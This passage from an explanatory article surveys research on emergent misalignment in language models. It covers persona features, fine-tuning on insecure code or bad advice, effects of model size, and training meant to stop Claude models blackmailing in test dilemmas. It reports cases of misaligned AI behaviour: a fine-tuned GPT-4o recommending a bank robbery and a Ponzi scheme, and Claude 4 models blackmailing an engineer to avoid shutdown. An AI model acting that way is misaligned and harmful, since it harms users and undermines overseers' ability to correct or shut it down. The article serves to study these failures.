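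Most people would correctly choose y = x here because it is simpler. In a language model, a preference for simple rules may instead favour the harmful rule. The two leading explanations of emergent misalignment both concern why the model learned the broad rule.

### A villain in the training text

One explanation is that the model had already learned the broad rule as part of a character. Before fine-tuning, a language model learns to continue all kinds of text, including the speech of villains. Code with a hidden flaw is more likely to come from a malicious programmer than from a competent assistant. Fine-tuning on such code can therefore reduce the training error by strengthening the model's representation of malicious characters, who also give bad advice about money and health.

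Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad examples. They then added each feature to the original model's activity and checked for harmful answers.

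Ten features had the strongest effect. The strongest, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm.

This is good evidence that such a representation can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works only through these features, because the team selected them for their effect on harmful answers.

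Other results from the same study fit the explanation. Training on incorrect advice in any of eight subjects, from law to car maintenance, also produced broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o with no prior safety training was affected about as much, so the misalignment cannot simply result from fine-tuning erasing safety training.

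Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers instead of showing it examples of them. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, yet misalignment still spread. The team infers that the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour that training could easily strengthen. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

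Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

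Narrow fine-tuning may do more than change a model's character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. The models' answers became cruder after fine-tuning, although they should have played these roles as well as before if fine-tuning had only replaced the helpful assistant with a villain. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19 to 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised it, to 48 per cent, so much of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself.

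### Why the broad rule may be easier to learn

The other explanation is about how easily training reaches each rule. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data developed a similar internal representation of misalignment. They argue that the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data better. This is compatible with the explanation about characters, since a model that has already learned to represent villains needs to change less to reach the broad solution.

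A small calculation shows how ease of learning could produce a broad rule. Suppose one coefficient, g, makes all answers more harmful, and another, n, affects only answers to coding requests. The model has a strong general feature to build on but only a weak one for harm confined to code, so a unit of n has half the effect of a unit of g. To fit the coding examples, the two must satisfy

g + 0.5n = 1

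A purely narrow solution, with g = 0 and n = 2, has a sum of squared coefficients of 4. The smallest possible sum is 0.8, at g = 0.8 and n = 0.4. A training method that favours small coefficients will therefore make answers to unrelated questions 80 per cent as harmful as answers to coding requests. Small coefficients protected against fitting noise in the curve-fitting examples, but here they extend harmful behaviour from coding requests to unrelated questions.

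Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by training one model on risky financial advice with 29 different schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule produced clearly less harm elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well or better. This result is expected if narrow solutions are hard to reach, but the test was weak because all 29 runs may have ended up at much the same solution, and the team tried only one model and one dataset.

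What a model learned before fine-tuning also seems to affect how far narrow training spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial world of 96 combinations of subject and task, each with a good and a bad way of answering. The researchers trained a model to answer in the good way, then briefly retrained it on bad answers for a single combination. For a hard task, the bad answers spread more widely to other combinations when the original training had covered more of those combinations. The spread, measured as a fraction of the change on the retrained combination, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the original training made little difference.

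#### Do a few good examples cure it?

In the calculation above, adding harmless answers to ordinary questions would force g to zero. To fit the coding examples, n would then have to be 2, and the harm would be confined to code. Further training on good examples seems to help. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well.

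Further training on good examples may make the harm from narrow training harder to find without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight test questions. When the researchers added instructions resembling the original coding data, it again gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight.

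Superficial features of the data can also make a fix look stronger than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, retraining on the risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

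### Which models does it affect?

Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four large models on secure or insecure code and scored their answers to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
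| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Smaller models show the effect less consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, and counted the effect as consistent if the difference was statistically significant both times. Only two models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect once.

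Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in eight open models, which they fine-tuned on 13 harmful datasets. They tested each model on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. To allow for differences between the original models, they calculated

score = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if bad answers rise from 10 to 28 per cent, the score is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. The average score was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, a model five times as large. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

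The choice of data and questions explains part of the disagreement. All eight models had 70 billion parameters or fewer, and after training on insecure code they gave almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. This agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models. Other datasets had much larger effects, and even insecure code raised the score for discrimination to 0.18, an effect that the original eight questions did not detect.

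The two newest models in the comparison were affected least. Gemma-4-31B had an average score of 0.08, although it scored 0.43 for deception. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, but it may still be susceptible. Domingues and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that adjusts only certain parts of a network, and it leaves many of the relevant parts of Qwen3.8 unchanged because of the model's unusual design. The newest closed model in any of these studies is GPT-4.1, so the studies don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would react to the same training.

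### A resemblance to overfitting and to fear

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment to overtraining because stopping training early often prevented it. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this copy came after 8 of about 40 steps, when the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. The average over the seven runs that showed the effect was also 93 per cent. These copies may still have been slightly misaligned, since a small difference can easily fail to reach significance.

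Early stopping reduces both the misalignment and overfitting, but the two are otherwise not very similar. The models trained on each of the 5,400 examples only once, so they were still seeing new examples when the misalignment appeared. Unlike overfitted models, they generally kept or improved the skill they were trained in, while their answers to other questions became harmful.

Human overgeneralisation is a closer comparison because, as in the circle experiments, what is learned extends beyond the training cases, but unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a language model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmful its answers became.

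The comparison fails in one respect, because meeting friendly dogs can correct a bitten person's fear, but another 6,000 coding examples would not have corrected GPT-4o. None of those examples would have shown how to answer a bored user.

### Safety training that stayed close to the test

Training can also produce a rule that is too narrow. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, some Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tried to train this behaviour out.

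They first wrote thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Its average rate of misconduct on three test dilemmas fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

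Training of this kind did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations very different from the test.

Another dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. After training on only 3 million tokens of this data, Claude did as well on the test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. This training also produced the best overall result on the audit.

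The quality of the answers mattered as much as the subject. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate on the test was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The team compared many datasets on the same few dilemmas, so the best scores are probably slightly inflated, but luck cannot explain a fall from 22 per cent to almost nothing.

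Models also improved when Kutasov and colleagues trained them on texts about the constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave well, though none of this material was aimed at the test dilemmas. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards.

As with the insecure code, more than one rule could fit the test-like examples. A model could do well on them by learning to turn down an obvious chance to sabotage a rival, or by learning not to harm people for the sake of a goal. Testing it on new dilemmas of the same type wouldn't show which rule it had learned, and only the broader one would help in a different kind of situation. Including reasons in the examples makes the model more likely to learn the broader rule, but adding them to test-like dilemmas was apparently not enough, since the model trained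 on advice still did better on the audit.

This failure is closer to overfitting than emergent misalignment is. The score on one test improved far more than the conduct it was supposed to measure, as can happen when developers tune a model to a benchmark. But Claude behaved well in test dilemmas that were not in its training data, so it had not memorised the test or learned incidental details of particular transcripts. What it had learned was real but largely confined to dilemmas of that type, like the effect of living with relatives in the schizophrenia model.

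Kutasov and colleagues show that some alignment training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but this is not yet typical. In December 2026, seven months after their report, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the overall judgement of a team at the same company, not the result of one experiment, and it does not contradict the success with ethical advice. Lindsey's team now works on monitors that examine a model's internal activity while it is in use, partly because tests and written reasoning can miss misconduct.
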